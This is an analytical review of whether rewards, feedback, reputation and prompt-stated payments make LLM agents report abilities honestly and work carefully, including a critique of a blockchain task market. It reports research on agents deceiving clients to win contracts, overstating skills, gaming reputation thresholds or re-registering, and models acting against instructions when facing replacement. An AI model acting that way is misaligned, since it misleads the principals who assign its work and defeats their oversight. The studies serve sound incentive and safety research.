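# Incentives for language-model agents in shared task systems: can rewards and feedback produce honest reports and careful work?

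## What a reward can mean for a language-model agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM agent is an LLM that can also act, for example by running tools, sending messages or bidding for work. In a shared task system, several agents draw on one pool of tasks, and a rule determines which agent does each task. These systems rely on agents to report their abilities honestly and do their assigned work carefully. Economists have studied for decades how to get people to do the same, and designers have borrowed their remedies, such as bonuses, penalties, reputations, auctions and scoring rules. Whether these remedies work for LLM agents depends a good deal on what a reward is for a program that has no bank account and often no memory of its last job.

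Suppose a coordinator program needs a fault fixed in the software that issues refunds for an online shop. Agent A puts its chance of success at 90 per cent, agent B at 70 and agent C at 60, so the coordinator picks A. A works where the coordinator can't watch, then returns a patch and a note saying it ran all the tests. The coordinator can't tell from the patch whether the note is true, and may find out only when a refund goes wrong.

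In economic terms, the coordinator (or the shop behind it) is the principal, the party that wants the work done and sets the rewards. A's real chance of success is hidden information, which A may know but the coordinator does not. Whether A ran the tests is hidden action. Economists call the resulting problems adverse selection and moral hazard, respectively. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) traces the hidden information to ordinary engineering facts, none of which requires bad intent: each agent works from its own limited text, which the supervisor never sees; nobody can determine a model's policy from its internal parameters; and the supervisor often cannot see the agent's reasoning. The paper's further premise, that an agent's goals may diverge from the principal's, is more open to dispute. It rests on simulated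 settings in which models facing replacement acted against their instructions.

A principal has tools other than rewards. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the standard ones to organisations that adopt a model: screening (the principal tests the agent beforehand), signalling (the agent offers evidence about itself) and monitoring (the principal inspects the work). The coordinator could set a trial task or read A's test logs. Rewards become attractive when such checking takes too many resources.

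Rauba and colleagues give the example of a gold mine. A find is worth $2,000 to the owner and a poor result $500, and hard work by the miner raises the chance of a find from one third to two thirds. The owner can't see how hard the miner works. Under a fixed wage the miner shirks, so the owner pays nothing and the expected profit is $1,000. If the owner instead pays $100 only when the miner finds gold, hard work raises the miner's expected pay by about $33. If that is enough to make up for the extra effort, the miner works hard, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

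A rule with this property is incentive compatible, meaning that the agent does best by reporting truthfully and, where effort matters, doing the work as asked. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, require both at once because an agent can misreport and also shirk. A might overstate its skill to get the refund job and then skip the tests, and a rule that deters each of these alone may not deter both together. They also assume that a capable agent can hide its ability but a weak one cannot fake it. That is reasonable when the principal runs an evaluation, but the coordinator in the refund case ran none, so a weak agent can claim any ability.

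### What the economic results assume

The guarantees are theorems about a utility maximiser, an agent that ranks outcomes consistently and always picks the option with the highest expected value to itself. To apply them to A, we have to assume that its preferences are stable, that it correctly works out which option is best for it, and that it values the reward offered.

The evidence that language models have stable preferences is mixed. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose among investments that differed in expected return and risk. The models ranked the options consistently and almost never took one that was plainly worse. But moving an option to another place in the menu could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other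 two. These changes affected the strength of preferences but mostly not their order, so they alter choices only when a model is close to indifferent. This is a problem for incentive design, because a principal who offers the smallest sufficient bonus leaves the agent almost indifferent.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models what a person would pay for an item and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. This finding is more relevant to how agents bid on somebody's behalf than to any preferences of their own. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results of rationality tests vary with the prompt, the model, the version and the domain, and do not establish a stable utility function. Much of this is compatible with the account of Bergemann and colleagues. On one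 of their readings, "AI preferences" is only shorthand for coherent choices, and they accept that the preferences may depend on the prompt. A guarantee would then cover A under one set of instructions, and a designer who rewrote the instructions would have to check whether it still held.

Correct calculation is easier to test. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran a bargaining game in which two agents split 100 tokens in proportion to the valuations they stated, so an agent could gain tokens by overstating. The penalty for misstatement was 0, 80 or 250, and at 250 lying always left an agent worse off. At that level, five models that reason step by step before answering almost stopped lying, while Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in the group without such reasoning, barely changed. Zaman and colleagues think it was not working through the trade-off. The result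 is weak evidence about current systems, because only one such model was tested and it is old, but it does show that identical rules can produce different behaviour when a model does not do the arithmetic.

### Five ways a reward can reach an agent

The remaining assumption is that the agent values the payoff. This is hard to discuss without specifying what the payoff physically is. There are at least five possibilities, and they work by different mechanisms.

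**A stated reward** is a payment, penalty or consequence described to the model in its prompt. For example, the coordinator could tell A that a working patch will earn it $100, without actually paying it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether stated rewards motivate models. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and fitted a ranking for each model that predicted about 94 per cent of its further choices. They then set writing and translation tasks as a competition and told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the model to do well won 76.8 per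 cent of comparisons in the same set-up, so the work could be improved and the judges could detect the improvement. However, the prizes were good causes and policies, and a prize closer to the agent's own task might work better.

Zaman and colleagues found seemingly the opposite, since the bargaining penalty changed behaviour a great deal. They separate "binding" incentives, which enter the payoff formula, from "inert" ones, which restate a goal the agent already has, as in "you are graded on accuracy". The distinction is useful, but their case for it is weaker than the labels suggest. They compare effect sizes across games that measure different things, and two of the six models responded appreciably in an email-sorting task that they count as inert. The bargaining penalty was also only text and numbers to the models, but unlike the inert incentives, it changed which move won the game they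 were playing.

**Performance feedback** puts information about past results into the agent's context or the system's records. The coordinator might show A that four of its last ten patches failed. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had two agents bid for a client's contract. Each agent had a private profile of its true abilities, but the client saw only what the agents claimed. After a session, an agent reviewed the transcript, wrote down what it had learned and revised its own instructions. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stayed the same. When the rules allowed deception, one revision raised the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen model from 12 to 56 per cent, and the model also made false claims more often. The feedback shifted its behaviour towards what the client's choices rewarded.

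**Selection by the system** can improve results without changing any agent. Suppose A succeeds on 90 per cent of jobs and C on 50 per cent. The system succeeds 70 per cent of the time if the coordinator splits the work evenly, and 86 per cent if it sends A nine jobs in ten. Being chosen may bring an agent an allocation benefit, such as more tasks, exposure or influence, but the system improves whether or not any agent cares about that benefit.

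*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes markets of twenty agents that ran on the same model and differed only in their standing instructions. Every agent earned 100 units for any answer to an arithmetic problem. One market fined wrong answers 500 units, and the other charged one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that an agent wrote. Bankrupt agents were replaced by agents with altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions. No agent learned the payment rule, received feedback or remembered anything. Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market with fines. It fell from 37 to 10 per cent in the market that charged for length, where agents that wrote out their working went bankrupt. In a control without payments, which replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. That rise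 was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the copying step accounts for part of the improvement in the market with fines. Copying cannot explain the fall in the other market, because accuracy did not fall in the control.

Selection also need not favour what a utility maximiser would do. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model copies of an agent in an environment that rewards finishing the task in 80 per cent of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20 per cent. Any copy that takes the unrewarded action leaves no successors. A copy that always goes for the task has the best individual odds, 80 per cent, but a population of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The population that grows fastest has 80 per cent of its copies go for the task and 20 per cent follow the rule, even though its average member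 succeeds only 68 per cent of the time. A behaviour can therefore survive selection without giving the individual agent its best odds of reward. The result depends on all copies facing the same conditions at once and on failed copies leaving no successors, so it won't describe every task market.

**A training reward** is a number that developers use to update a model's weights so that behaviour which scored well becomes more likely. It can change what a model does. Buchanan and Foster, for example, retrained an open model toward chosen levels of risk tolerance, and its later choices matched the targets closely. What the model comes to value is a separate question. Turner, in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reward builds habits of thought into a network and should not be read as a utility function the trained agent holds. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash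 strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, and it may never come to value the reward signal itself. Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, reply that pursuing reward for its own sake, following a bundle of trained habits and holding some unrelated long-term goal can all produce behaviour that scores well in training. So a high score for running the tests doesn't show why A runs them, and the reason could affect whether A still runs them when nobody is scoring.

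**Payment to the operator** goes to the company or person who runs the agent. Suppose the shop pays A's developer $5 for each working patch and takes back $50 for each broken one. The payments themselves don't change the model, but the developer values money and can calculate, so ordinary contract theory applies to the developer. The developer might rewrite A's instructions, buy it more computing time or keep it away from refund software. Whether A's reports become more honest depends on whether the developer knows how to make them so. Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards to an AI agent can be free and unlimited, and one of their strongest multi-agent results relies on this. The assumption holds when the reward is a number in a training run, but not when it is money paid to a developer.

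Evidence about one route therefore carries over poorly to another. Zhou and Ackerman's null result concerns sentences in a prompt, and a developer could accept it and still expect a training reward to improve the same essays. Pilgrim and colleagues' markets greatly changed accuracy even though the agents were not told about the fine, so the results cannot show that an agent would work harder if told about it. Some designers of task markets claim that agents without rewards lack the motivation to be honest or careful. That claim means something different for each route, and motivation is irrelevant to selection.

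Real systems also combine these routes. For example, a coordinator might keep a reputation score for each agent, tell the agents that the score matters, show them their own scores and give more work to high scorers. That system uses a stated reward, performance feedback and selection together. If honesty then improves, researchers would have to switch off the parts one at a time to find out which one caused it.

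### Scoring a confidence report

One borrowed tool is simple enough to work through in full. The coordinator asks A for its probability of success, waits to see whether the patch works, and then pays according to the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Brier's original is a penalty, so lower is better. Turned round into a reward it is

score = 1 − (report − outcome)²

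where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Suppose A believes its patch has a 0.6 chance of working. If it reports 0.6, it scores 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 when the patch works and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 when it fails, so its expected score is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76. If it reports 0.9, it scores 0.99 on success but only 0.19 on failure, and its expected score falls to 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.19 = 0.67. In general, an agent with belief *p* that reports *r* expects 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when *r* equals *p*, so reporting the true belief earns the highest expected score. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The calculation assumes that A gets only the score, so it leaves out anything A gains from being chosen.

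An agent may instead sincerely believe that its success rate is 0.9 when it is really 0.6. It reports 0.9, expects a reward of 0.91, and averages 0.67 over many jobs, exactly what the exaggerator gets. The coordinator's records look the same in both cases. Both agents are badly calibrated, because their stated confidence doesn't match their actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent would complete 70 per cent of the jobs it rates at 70 per cent. The exaggerator made a strategic misreport, which means that it reported something other than its belief because it gains by doing so. The sincere agent made an honest mistake, which means that it truthfully reported a wrong belief.

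Telling a lie from a mistake takes evidence of what the agent believed, apart from what it said. Ying and colleagues wrote each bidder's true abilities into its instructions, so a claim that contradicted them couldn't come from ignorance. When the rules didn't mention deception, between 84 and 94 per cent of single-bid sessions contained at least one falsehood, depending on the model, though this measure counts one exaggeration in a sales pitch the same as a complete invention. A's coordinator has no such profile, but it could ask A the same question in a setting where no job depends on the answer. If A says 60 per cent there and 90 when bidding, the coordinator can reasonably suspect strategy, though the reworded question may account for some of the gap. If A says 90 both times, it is probably just wrong.

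A proper score corrects a strategic misreport if the agent responds to it, because the agent already has a more accurate estimate and now expects to score higher by reporting it. The score does not by itself correct an honest mistake. An agent that believes its chance of success is 0.9 already maximizes its expected score by reporting 0.9, so multiplying the stakes by ten gives it no reason to report 0.6. It would need to see its own failures, or developers would have to retrain it. Otherwise, a coordinator with a long enough record can leave agent A unchanged and treat its reports of 90% as 60%.

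## A task market that updates agents' reputations

Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, claim that agents "lack motivation" to report their abilities honestly or work carefully unless something rewards or penalises them. They propose a market in which agents bid for tasks and a public record tracks each agent's results. The record is stored on a blockchain, a ledger that is copied across many computers and that nobody can secretly rewrite. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain, register the agents, assign the tasks and update the record.

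### How an agent gets a task

An agent joins by creating a cryptographic key pair and sending the contract the public key, a role and a list of skills. The contract checks that the address is new, that no required field is empty and that the key has the right format. It does not check whether the agent has the skills it lists. Fixed skill labels would keep promotional language from influencing which agent is chosen. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports that praise in a tool's description alone changed which tool some language models picked. But labels can also be false, so a registry would still have to verify them.

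When a task arrives, a language model reads the description and lists the skills it needs. The contract then scores each agent:

score = *a* × skill match + *b* × reputation − *c* × workload

The skill match is the average of the agent's recorded weights on the skills the task needs. Each weight is between 0 and 1, and so is reputation. Workload is the number of tasks the agent already has. The designer sets *a*, *b* and *c*.

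Suppose the fault in the refund software needs two skills, debugging and database work. Agent A is good at debugging (0.8) but poor with databases (0.1), and agent B is good at both (0.8 each). Both are idle and have a reputation of 0.5. With *a* and *b* set to 1, honest records give A a score of 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and B a score of 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The contract converts scores into chances with a softmax formula:

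chance of assignment = e^(agent's score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all eligible agents

A gets the task with a chance of 41 per cent and B with 59. The better match usually wins, but weaker agents still get some work and so some opportunity to build a record. (The paper's pseudocode instead gives the task to whichever agent has the highest chance, which would be B every time.)

Each agent decides whether to bid by working out its expected utility:

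utility = chance of assignment × reward − β × workload − γ × skill mismatch

The system measures the mismatch by converting each recorded weight to a yes or no, with 0.4 as the threshold, and counting the required skills that the agent lacks. A lacks one, so if the task pays 10 tokens and each missing skill subtracts 2 tokens, A's utility is 0.41 × 10 − 2 = 2.1. Agents bid only when their utility is above zero.

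### How the record changes

After a task, the agent receives a performance score between 0 and 1 that combines the quality of the work with its promptness. The contract uses it to update the agent's reputation by a moving average:

new reputation = λ × old reputation + (1 − λ) × performance score

With λ at 0.8, an agent with a reputation of 0.5 that scores 0.9 rises to 0.58. The influence of any one result shrinks by a fifth with each later task, so an agent can recover from an old failure, and a long run of similar scores pulls its reputation towards their average. The same kind of formula updates the weight of each skill that the task used. Agents that do well therefore build better records and get more tasks.

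Qi and colleagues conclude that an agent has "no rational incentive" to exaggerate its skills or take on more work than it can handle. In economic terms, they claim that the market is incentive compatible.

### The simulation

The test of the design used 20 agents, each with access to OpenAI's GPT-4, and ran for 50 rounds of five tasks each. The tasks came from ALFRED, a benchmark of household instructions such as picking up a book, and each task needed two to four of ten skills. Each agent started with a reputation of 0.5 and randomly drawn skill weights, most of them low.

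The success rate rose from 80 per cent in the first round to 94 per cent in the last, and the average quality score rose from 0.75 to 0.89. Agents also bid less often, taking 92 per cent of their opportunities to bid in round 1, 73 per cent by round 20, and 55 per cent from round 40 onward. Qi and colleagues interpret this fall as a learned strategy of avoiding tasks that agents were unqualified for or too busy to do.

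### Why overclaiming pays at first

Suppose A registers with a database weight of 0.8 instead of 0.1. Its skill match is now 0.8, its score equals B's, and its chance of assignment rises from 41 to 50 per cent. The mismatch cost is supposed to punish overclaiming, but overclaiming removes it, because the system computes the cost from the record, which now shows both skills. A's utility rises from 2.1 to 5.0.

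A still gains by lying even if the mismatch cost represents a real burden, because A will struggle with the database whatever it declared. The cost stays at 2, but the better chance of assignment raises A's utility from 2.1 to 3.0. The underlying problem is that nothing in the formula depends on whether a declaration is true, so two agents that make the same declaration face the same figures even if only one of them has the skill.

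Two details of the design affect how much an agent gains by overstating its skills. First, Qi and colleagues describe an eligibility check that rejects any agent whose declared skills don't cover the whole task. Under this check, A has no chance of getting the task if it is honest and a 50 per cent chance if it is dishonest. The check apparently did not apply to bids in the simulation, where agents at first bid on nearly everything, including tasks they matched only marginally. Second, the mismatch formula as printed also counts declared skills that the task does not need, although the text describes it as counting only missing ones. An agent that declared a database skill would then be penalized on every task without a database, which would discourage true claims as much as false ones.

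The formula also doesn't reward careful work. It multiplies the reward by the chance of getting the task and leaves out the chance of success, so an agent that skips the tests expects the same payment as one that runs them. In the example from Rauba and colleagues, by contrast, the miner earned the bonus only on finding gold.

So only later feedback can make honesty and care worthwhile for an agent. Suppose λ and its counterpart for skills are both 0.8 (Qi and colleagues give no values), and that A scores 0.2 overall and 0.1 on the database part each time it wins a task like this one. After the first failure, A's chance of winning the next such task falls from 50 to 47 per cent, still above the 41 per cent it would have had by being honest. Its database weight drops below the threshold and its chance falls just under 41 per cent only after the fourth failure, by which time A has collected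 the reward four times.

A lower smoothing constant corrects a false claim faster; at 0.9, the skill weight takes nine failures to fall below the threshold. The contract made 245 reputation updates in the whole simulation, or about twelve per agent. If a typical task used three of the ten skills, it scored each of an agent's skills about four times, so at 0.8 a false claim would have lasted for roughly the whole run.

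*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) states that, in general, overclaiming stops benefiting an agent only when the agent loses more by keeping up the claim, through tests and damaged reputation, than it gains. Reputation could satisfy this condition in a long-running market with accurate scoring, provided that the agent cares about its future tasks. But Qi and colleagues don't show that their constants satisfy it. Agents that plan ahead can also manage their reputations strategically, and in this market they may be able to discard them. The contract rejects only addresses that have already been registered, so an agent with a poor record could register again under a new key and return to the default reputation.

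Other designs deal with the temptation when agents bid. Some auctions, for example, set payments so that a truthful bid is an agent's best choice even before its reputation is updated.

### What the simulation could not test

A falling success rate for dishonest agents would have been good evidence that feedback works. The simulation could not have produced one, because it decided each outcome with this formula:

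chance of success = η × share of required skills on the agent's record × (1 − ζ × workload)

η is a base rate, and ζ sets how much a heavy workload lowers the chance of success. The formula uses each agent's recorded skills. If A falsely declared database skills, the simulator would treat it as having them, and A's chance of success would double. Its good results would then confirm the false claim. The simulation has no separate variable for what an agent can really do, so no agent in it could lie about its skills.

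The bids are not evidence about motivation either, because every agent followed the same fixed rule of bidding if its computed utility was positive. When the bid rate fell, only the inputs to that rule had changed. For instance, average workload rose from 2.1 to 2.9 tasks, which alone would push some utilities below zero. Nothing in the reported procedure lets GPT-4 decide to exaggerate, decline a task or take more care, so it matters little that GPT-4 is now an old model.

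The simulation also has no condition without the incentives. A test of the claim would give each agent a private set of true skills, as Ying and colleagues did with their bidders, and make outcomes depend on those skills. The language model would write its own declaration and choose its own bids. Running the market with and without the penalties would then show whether they make false declarations less common. Qi and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the framework assumes "cooperative agent behavior", which is a large part of what the incentives were supposed to produce.

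### Figures that fit poorly together

Some of the reported results are also hard to reconcile. The average quality score over the run was 0.82, but the average final reputation was 0.488, slightly below the starting value of 0.5. Reputation is a moving average, so if an agent starts at 0.5 and its performance scores are around 0.82, its reputation has to rise. Even if the quality figure covered only successful tasks and failures scored zero, the average would be about 0.71, still above 0.5. Slow work could explain the gap if reputation penalized delay heavily and the quality figure left it out, but Qi and colleagues describe the quality figure as already including delay.

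In a worked example from rounds 31 and 32, three agents have reputations of 0.72, 0.76 and 0.84, but the highest reputation in the market at round 50 was 0.558. All three reputations would have had to fall sharply during the market's most successful period, so the example is probably an illustration rather than an extract from the same run.

The evidence for specialisation is weak too. Qi and colleagues report that a "distinct clustering" of expertise had emerged by round 50, with four agents strongest in spatial planning and three in breaking tasks into steps. They also measured the entropy of each agent's skill weights, which is high when the weights are evenly spread and falls as an agent specialises. The average barely changed, from 2.31 bits at the start to 2.315 at the end, and they note that the agents "retained generalist profiles". The clustering could have arisen without learning.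 If 20 agents each had a top skill picked at random from ten, the chance that at least four would share the same top skill is over 80%.

Each round has five tasks that either succeed or fail, so a single round's success rate must be a multiple of 20 per cent. The first round's 80.15 per cent must therefore be an average over repeated runs or a computed probability, but the paper doesn't specify which. The outcome formula also caps success at the share of required skills on record, yet round 50 has a success rate of 94 per cent and a reported skill match of 0.89 in a table and 0.765 in the text. The reported match may use the finer-grained weights, which would explain some of the discrepancy.

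### Better routing without better behaviour

The results do support the claim that a system can route tasks better by keeping records. In this simulation that was close to guaranteed, because the contract favours agents with the right skills on record and the simulator makes those agents succeed. Reputation itself can't have contributed much. The final scores ranged from 0.429 to 0.558, and reputation has a weight of 1 in the matching score, so the top agent is only about 14 per cent more likely to be chosen than the bottom one, other things equal.

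Experiments in which agents differ in ability provide better evidence for routing. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, instructed copies of the model DeepSeek-R1 to work at low, medium or high ability, without giving the coordinator these levels. The agents rated one another's solutions, and ratings from agents with a high reputation counted for more. Within 30 coding problems, the reputations of the strong and weak agents had separated. When the coordinator used reputation and cost to pick three agents from a pool of 18, the system solved 92.9 per cent of problems at the first attempt, against 88.3 per cent for the next-best system. The comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reputation. But the prompts fixed each agent's ability, so reputations could help only by changing which agents got the work.

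Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART*, ran the comparison that Qi and colleagues left out. Their market is a close successor, with the same ten skill labels and a similar moving average, and they switched its parts off one at a time in five simulated runs of 150 rounds. The results were:

| Version of the market | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Skill matching only | 89.07% |
| Skill matching and reputation | 90.40% |
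| Full system without incentives | 90.10% |
| Full system | 93.33% |

Results within each version varied by about 2 points from run to run, so the 1.3-point difference from adding reputation could easily be chance. The 3.2-point difference from adding incentives is more convincing, but its cause is unclear because the incentive is an award computed after each task and isn't in the equation that selects agents or the one that updates reputations.

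Kumal and colleagues also added three agents scripted to corrupt 60, 70 or 100 per cent of their outputs from round 30. The system took two rounds to exclude the worst agent and twenty to exclude the mildest. The success rate was 87.6 per cent during the attack and 99.8 per cent afterwards. The bad agents stopped getting tasks but did not improve. For many principals, excluding them would be good enough. Kumal and colleagues point out that an agent that knew the exclusion threshold could stay just under it, but they did not test such an agent.

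This routing depends on the recorded scores being truthful. In Qi and colleagues' system, scores come from automated measures or from whoever issued the task, and the blockchain preserves a score whether or not it is true. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a public registry of this kind, ERC-8004, where agents declare their own services and almost anyone can rate them. On each of the three blockchains examined, at least 98 per cent of the ratings came with no evidence that the rater had ever paid the agent or given it a task. On the cheapest of the three, a single top rating costing about a quarter of a cent was typically enough to raise an agent's average to 90 out of 100.

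## Promising money or threatening penalties in the prompt

The agents in Qi and colleagues' market could not react to the tokens offered, because a fixed formula set their bids. A more direct test is to write an offer into a model's prompt and compare its work with and without the offer. Many users believe such offers help, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them".

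Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, tested promises, threats and other appeals on two sets of hard exam questions, 198 in science and 100 in engineering. Five models answered each question 25 times under each of nine prompts, one plain and eight that added something to it. Two offered a tip, either $1,000 or a trillion dollars. Three made threats: to punch the model, to kick a puppy, and to report the model to HR. The other three were a plea that the answer mattered for the user's career, a story in which the model needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, and a forwarded email saying that the model would be shut down unless it answered correctly every time.

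No tip or threat reliably helped. Of the 80 comparisons with the plain prompt, one for each combination of addition, model and question set, 15 were statistically significant. Fourteen of the 15 involved two Gemini Flash models, and some showed higher scores while others showed lower ones. The cancer story raised one model's engineering score by nearly 10 percentage points. The email lowered scores because the models discussed it instead of answering the question.

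Accuracy on single questions changed much more, rising by up to 36 points and falling by up to 35. Much of this could be chance, so it doesn't establish that matching the threat to the question would work. If each change compares 25 attempts with 25 others, and the model normally gets the question right half the time, two batches under the same prompt would differ by 36 points or more once or twice in every hundred comparisons. The science questions alone allow nearly 8,000 comparisons.

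The five models are now old, and only one of them, o4-mini, reasons at length before answering. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 newer models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a grid and solving a small Sudoku. Some prompts offered $0.50 for each correct answer and others said there was no pay. Half of the prompts of each kind also told the model it was a human participant. Average accuracy was 68.1 per cent without pay and 68.6 per cent with it. Among the prompts that assigned the human role, it was 68.6 per cent with or without pay.

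Each of these averages covers 3,680 answers, so the study could have detected a fairly small overall effect. Converted roughly into percentage points, its statistical results are consistent with a true effect of pay between about −1 and +2. The study is much less informative about any one model on any one task, because each pairing had only 20 runs per prompt. At that sample size, one answer changes the score by 5 points, and a real gain of 10 points would be indistinguishable from random variation.

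The choice of tasks weakens the test further. Accuracy was already between 90 and 100 per cent on four of the eight tasks, so an offer of pay could hardly raise it. Sudoku (25 per cent) and zero-counting (27 per cent) left much more room for improvement, but Belotti and colleagues capped each response at 2,048 tokens, including the model's reasoning, and marked anything longer as wrong. A model that checked its Sudoku twice because of the offer could have exceeded the cap and been marked wrong.

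A prompt can influence how long a chain of steps a reasoning model writes before it answers. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far when they explain their result by saying that language models have "no effort margin" because each query sets off a fixed computation. Their data show only that this particular offer didn't improve these answers.

### Prizes built from a model's own preferences

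Money may be the wrong prize for a language model. In their sponsored competitions, Zhou and Ackerman took the prizes from each model's own ranking of outcomes. These outcomes involved saving people of different religions or countries, saving animals, or enacting policies. The ranking gave each outcome a utility, and the larger the gap between two utilities, the more reliably the model picked the outcome with the higher utility. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, ranked saving 60 humans highest on the animal list and saving one jellyfish lowest. Among policies, it ranked a $2 trillion climate programme first and a nationwide abortion ban last.

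The entries were essays, grant abstracts, translations from Chinese, and postmortems of technical incidents. Each trial compared an entry written for a prize the model had ranked in its top third with one written for a prize in its bottom third. Three other models judged each pair blind and could declare a tie.

They did so in 54 per cent of the 8,400 pairs. The table shows the results for the remaining pairs and for four further comparisons that used the same procedure.

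| First prompt versus second prompt | Share of decided comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome versus dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for effort versus no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator versus "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Preferred outcome versus the no-appeal prompt | 48.6% |
| Harmful outcome versus no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome had no clear advantage in any of the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks. However, each combination had about 140 decided comparisons, and after the correction for running 28 tests, a preferred outcome had to win roughly 63 per cent of them to show a clear advantage, so these tests could have missed smaller effects. The pooled figure is better evidence. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, which is consistent with a small effect but not a large one.

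The main evidence that the experiment could have detected an effect from offering a preferred outcome is that it detected one from an appeal for effort. This appeal, a closing passage about the importance of the competition and the need to perform well, produced a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the three exceptions were all in translation. The models therefore had room to improve on their results with the prompt that lacked the appeal, but offering a preferred outcome did no better than that prompt.

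The sentence about the sponsor can affect the writing, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that the models ignored it. When the sentence named a harmful cause, the essays were worse than those written with no sponsor in the prompt, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. They also let the models reason before writing, in case the main runs had given them no chance to consider the stakes, and again found no effect.

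The preferences might also have been too weak to matter. If so, the preferred side should have won more often as the gap in utility grew, but it did not do so over the whole range. The tenth of pairs with the widest gaps did have the highest win rate, 57.3 per cent. That figure comes from nearly 400 comparisons, so it is a little hard to dismiss as luck, but the most extreme of ten groups is more likely to look unusual by chance. A modest effect for very strong preferences remains possible.

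Models wrote worse abstracts when success would fund a harmful cause. It seems more likely that the harmful content triggered a trained caution, short of refusal, than that the consequences motivated the models. If disliking an outcome were enough to make a model do worse work, the effect should also have appeared with the dispreferred policies, several of which the models ranked extremely low. But a wider gap in utility didn't predict better work in any of the four domains.

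The contrasts don't remove every weakness. The prompts told the models to focus solely on the essay or project, which may have encouraged them to disregard the prize. Both judges and writers were language models, and the seven writers did not include the strongest models of the time. The finding also extends to code. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7 per cent with a preferred prize, 59.5 per cent with a dispreferred one and 57.3 per cent with none.

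Other work finds a similar gap between what models choose when asked and what they do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers, then used them to predict the models' choices in the last round of several games, where planning ahead was no longer needed. The predictions were wrong, most consistently about how much money the models would earn for themselves.

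The best counter-evidence is a small experiment by Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) in *Value Leakage*. They told three models to send some bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Models tried more times for recipients they rated more favourably in a separate question. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though with only about fifteen recipients, the last two correlations could be due to chance.

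These models are stronger than the ones Zhou and Ackerman used, and the number of retries measures effort more directly than the quality of an essay does. But the favoured outcome here was the task itself, whereas a reward is an outcome otherwise unrelated to the task. The result suggests that an agent may work harder on jobs whose purpose it rates highly, though it doesn't show that a principal can get the same effort by offering an unrelated reward.

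### Reported motivation, choice and effort

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate their motivation to do each of 1,305 tasks on a scale up to 100. The ratings were stable when the models were asked again. The ratings also predicted which of two tasks a model would pick, and correlated with how well it performed (between 0.33 and 0.41, with GPT-4o as the judge).

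This correlation is weak evidence that motivation drives performance. The tasks included counting to a billion, physical chores that no chatbot can do, and requests that a model should refuse. A model could report low motivation for such tasks and score badly on them just because it can't or shouldn't do them.

A better test is to change the motivation and hold the task fixed, which Nahum and colleagues did by adding a sentence to the prompt. An offer of $1,000 raised average reported motivation from 75 to 82, while judged performance fell from 5.41 to 5.22 on a seven-point scale. A threat of punishment raised reported motivation to 87, and performance fell to 4.87. None of the eight sentences meant to motivate improved average performance, though some helped particular models. A model's report that an offer motivates it is therefore a poor guide to whether the offer will improve its work.

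When offered $1,000, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote longer answers (830 tokens on average, up from 761) and the judge rated its effort higher, but its overall performance fell. This may be partly because Nahum and colleagues capped answers at 1,000 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longer ones.

Discouragement had a more consistent effect. Two sentences that presented the task as futile or meaningless lowered reported motivation, effort and performance on average. However, the futility sentence included the phrase "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try. Its effect is the opposite of that of Zhou and Ackerman's appeal, and neither effect requires the model to value a payoff.

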